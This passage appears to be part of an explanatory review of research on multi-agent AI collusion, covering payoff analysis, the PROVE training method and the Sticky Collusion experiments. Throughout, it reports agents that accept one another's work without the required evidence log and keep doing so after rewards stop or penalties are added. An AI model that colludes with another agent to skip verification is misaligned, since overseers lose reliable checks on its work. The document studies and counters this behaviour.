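One remedy is an extra penalty, λ, for accepting incorrect work. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct, and suppose the log is missing. Luo and colleagues analyse these payoffs:

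| | Work is correct (p) | Work is incorrect (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −(1 + λ) |
| Reject | −1 | +1 |

Accepting has the higher expected payoff when

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > −p + (1 − p).

Moving the terms in p to one side gives 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ), and so

λ < 2p/(1 − p) − 2.

This equals the paper's threshold, (4p − 2)/(1 − p). At p = 0.87 it is 11.4, close to the paper's figure of about 11. With a smaller penalty, unsupported acceptance remains the better choice. The required penalty rises with the agents' reliability and must exceed 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99.

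*PROVE* avoids this by making the training reward depend on whether the evidence arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | +1 if the work is correct, −1 if not | −1 if the work is correct, +1 if not |
| Complete log missing | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for any value of p. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original, so the reward does not rely on either agent to report this. *PROVE* also rewards agents for completing their own tasks correctly. When Luo and colleagues trained a comparison version without this reward, its agents became worse at those tasks.

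Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes each. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while success on the agents' own tasks stayed almost the same, at 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. In a version of the game where agents could send the complete log, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work that included the log, so they had not learned to reject everything.

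During these tests the agents still saw the original feedback that 86% of their rejections without the log were wrong, but the trained agents rarely acted on it. When paired with an untrained partner, they still accepted without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

The experiment covers one game and one kind of rule. Luo and colleagues say that the method requires a check on the evidence that is outside the agents' control, and that it does not cover evidence whose quality is a matter of judgment. The method could train a judge to demand a test log before accepting code, but not to give its honest opinion on whether the answer about the locked car would help a thief.

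### What remains after the incentive ends

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tested whether agents go back to following the rule when the reward for breaking it stops. Its agents checked code in a similar game, with three models and 15 pairs of agents per model. After both agents in a pair had accepted without the logs twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the logs.

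| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message explaining the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, and both agents' memories are erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

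Pairs that had never received the reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. The drop for GPT-6-Luna after the announcement was not consistent across pairs.

The unexplained penalty shows that changing a score may not change behaviour. Accepting without the log now earned an average of 10p − 10 points and rejecting earned 10(1 − p), so rejecting was at least as good for every p from 0 to 1. Most pairs still kept accepting. They had only four episodes to learn this, and they saw the penalty only as a lower reward.

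After one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, while the new agent never did. When the reward continued, many new agents learned to accept without the log too, and collusion often returned.

Making the rule possible to follow worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases. These agents were still willing to reject work, and they used the evidence once they could get it.

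Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. The results also depend on agents keeping a full record of earlier episodes, which a judge doesn't have if it grades every item in a new conversation. But if a developer has trained a judge on a badly chosen score, the resulting habit is in the model's weights, and a new conversation will not remove it.
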